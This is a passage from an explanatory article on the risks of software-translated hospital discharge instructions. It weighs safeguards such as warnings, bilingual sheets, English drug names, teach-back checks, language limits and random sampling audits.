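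The disagreement depends largely on what patients do with an English sheet. If most of them find someone reliable to read it, unreviewed software translation adds risk for little benefit, but it could hardly be worse than the English sheet if most patients leave that sheet unread or translate it with a phone. None of the studies described here followed both groups after they went home.

### Safeguards on the ward and on the page

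The HHS letter recommends a warning only for texts that don't need review, so adding one would not make an unreviewed medication change lawful. There is also little reason to expect a warning to prevent mistakes, since the "AI" label that Shekar and colleagues tested did not make readers significantly warier of inaccurate answers, though their study measured trust, not errors or harm. A warning that includes a specific action, such as asking the pharmacist to confirm each dose, might work better than a general statement that the translation may be wrong, but this too needs testing.

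Providing the English alongside the translation lets a pharmacist, a relative or the next physician compare the two versions, although only a bilingual reader can check every sentence. The London researchers did not test whether their bilingual consent form helped anyone find errors.

Hospitals can also leave the names of medicines in English. The Albanian and Portuguese translators in Wu and colleagues' study repeatedly asked for this so that patients could identify their medicines at the pharmacy. It would have prevented Google Translate from turning Coumadin into "soybean". The same translators objected when the software left abbreviations such as "PCP" (primary care physician) in English, so the exception should cover only medicine names.

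Asking patients to repeat their instructions can reveal a mistranslation, but only if they repeat what is on the sheet. Suppose an interpreter correctly says "one tablet twice a day" but the translated sheet says "two tablets once a day". A patient who repeats the interpreter's words will give the right answer and then take home a sheet with the wrong dose. The clinician should instead ask the patient to read the sheet and explain, through the interpreter, what they will take tomorrow morning.

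Many patients never get such a check. In the New York study, staff assessed understanding in 53% of discharges, and a typical discharge conversation lasted less than three minutes. Staff discussed when to return to the hospital with 63% of English speakers but only 42% of patients who preferred another language. The study did not measure whether checking understanding prevented errors or harm. Youdelman and de Kervor cite a 2017 study in which easier access to interpreters during a hospital stay reduced readmissions and saved an estimated $161,404 per hospital per month after subtracting the cost of interpreting. That result concerns spoken help throughout the stay, not checks on written translations.

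**Limits by language.** A hospital could allow software for Spanish and forbid it for Somali. The Seattle error rates imply that this would prevent many faulty sheets, though that estimate does not come from a trial. It would also exclude the patients who already get the least help. In the New England study, none of the 20 patients in the "other languages" group, which included speakers of Somali, Albanian and Tigrinya, received instructions they could read. The limit makes more sense if the hospital uses the translators' time saved on Spanish for the excluded languages.

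Section 1557 requires organisations with at least 15 employees to have a grievance procedure, and patients can also complain to HHS, but both routes depend on someone noticing a problem. A family that gives the wrong dose because of a fluent but incorrect translation may blame the illness or themselves, and a clinician who later reads the English in the chart will find the right dose. A low number of reports therefore doesn't establish that errors are rare, because people may not be able to detect them.

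Regular sampling would be more informative. If 2% of a hospital's sheets had a serious error, a bilingual reviewer who checked 150 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one faulty sheet (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). The reviewer would still have to recognize the error, and by then the families would already have the sheets. The hospital could phone the families with a correction and stop using the software for that kind of text.
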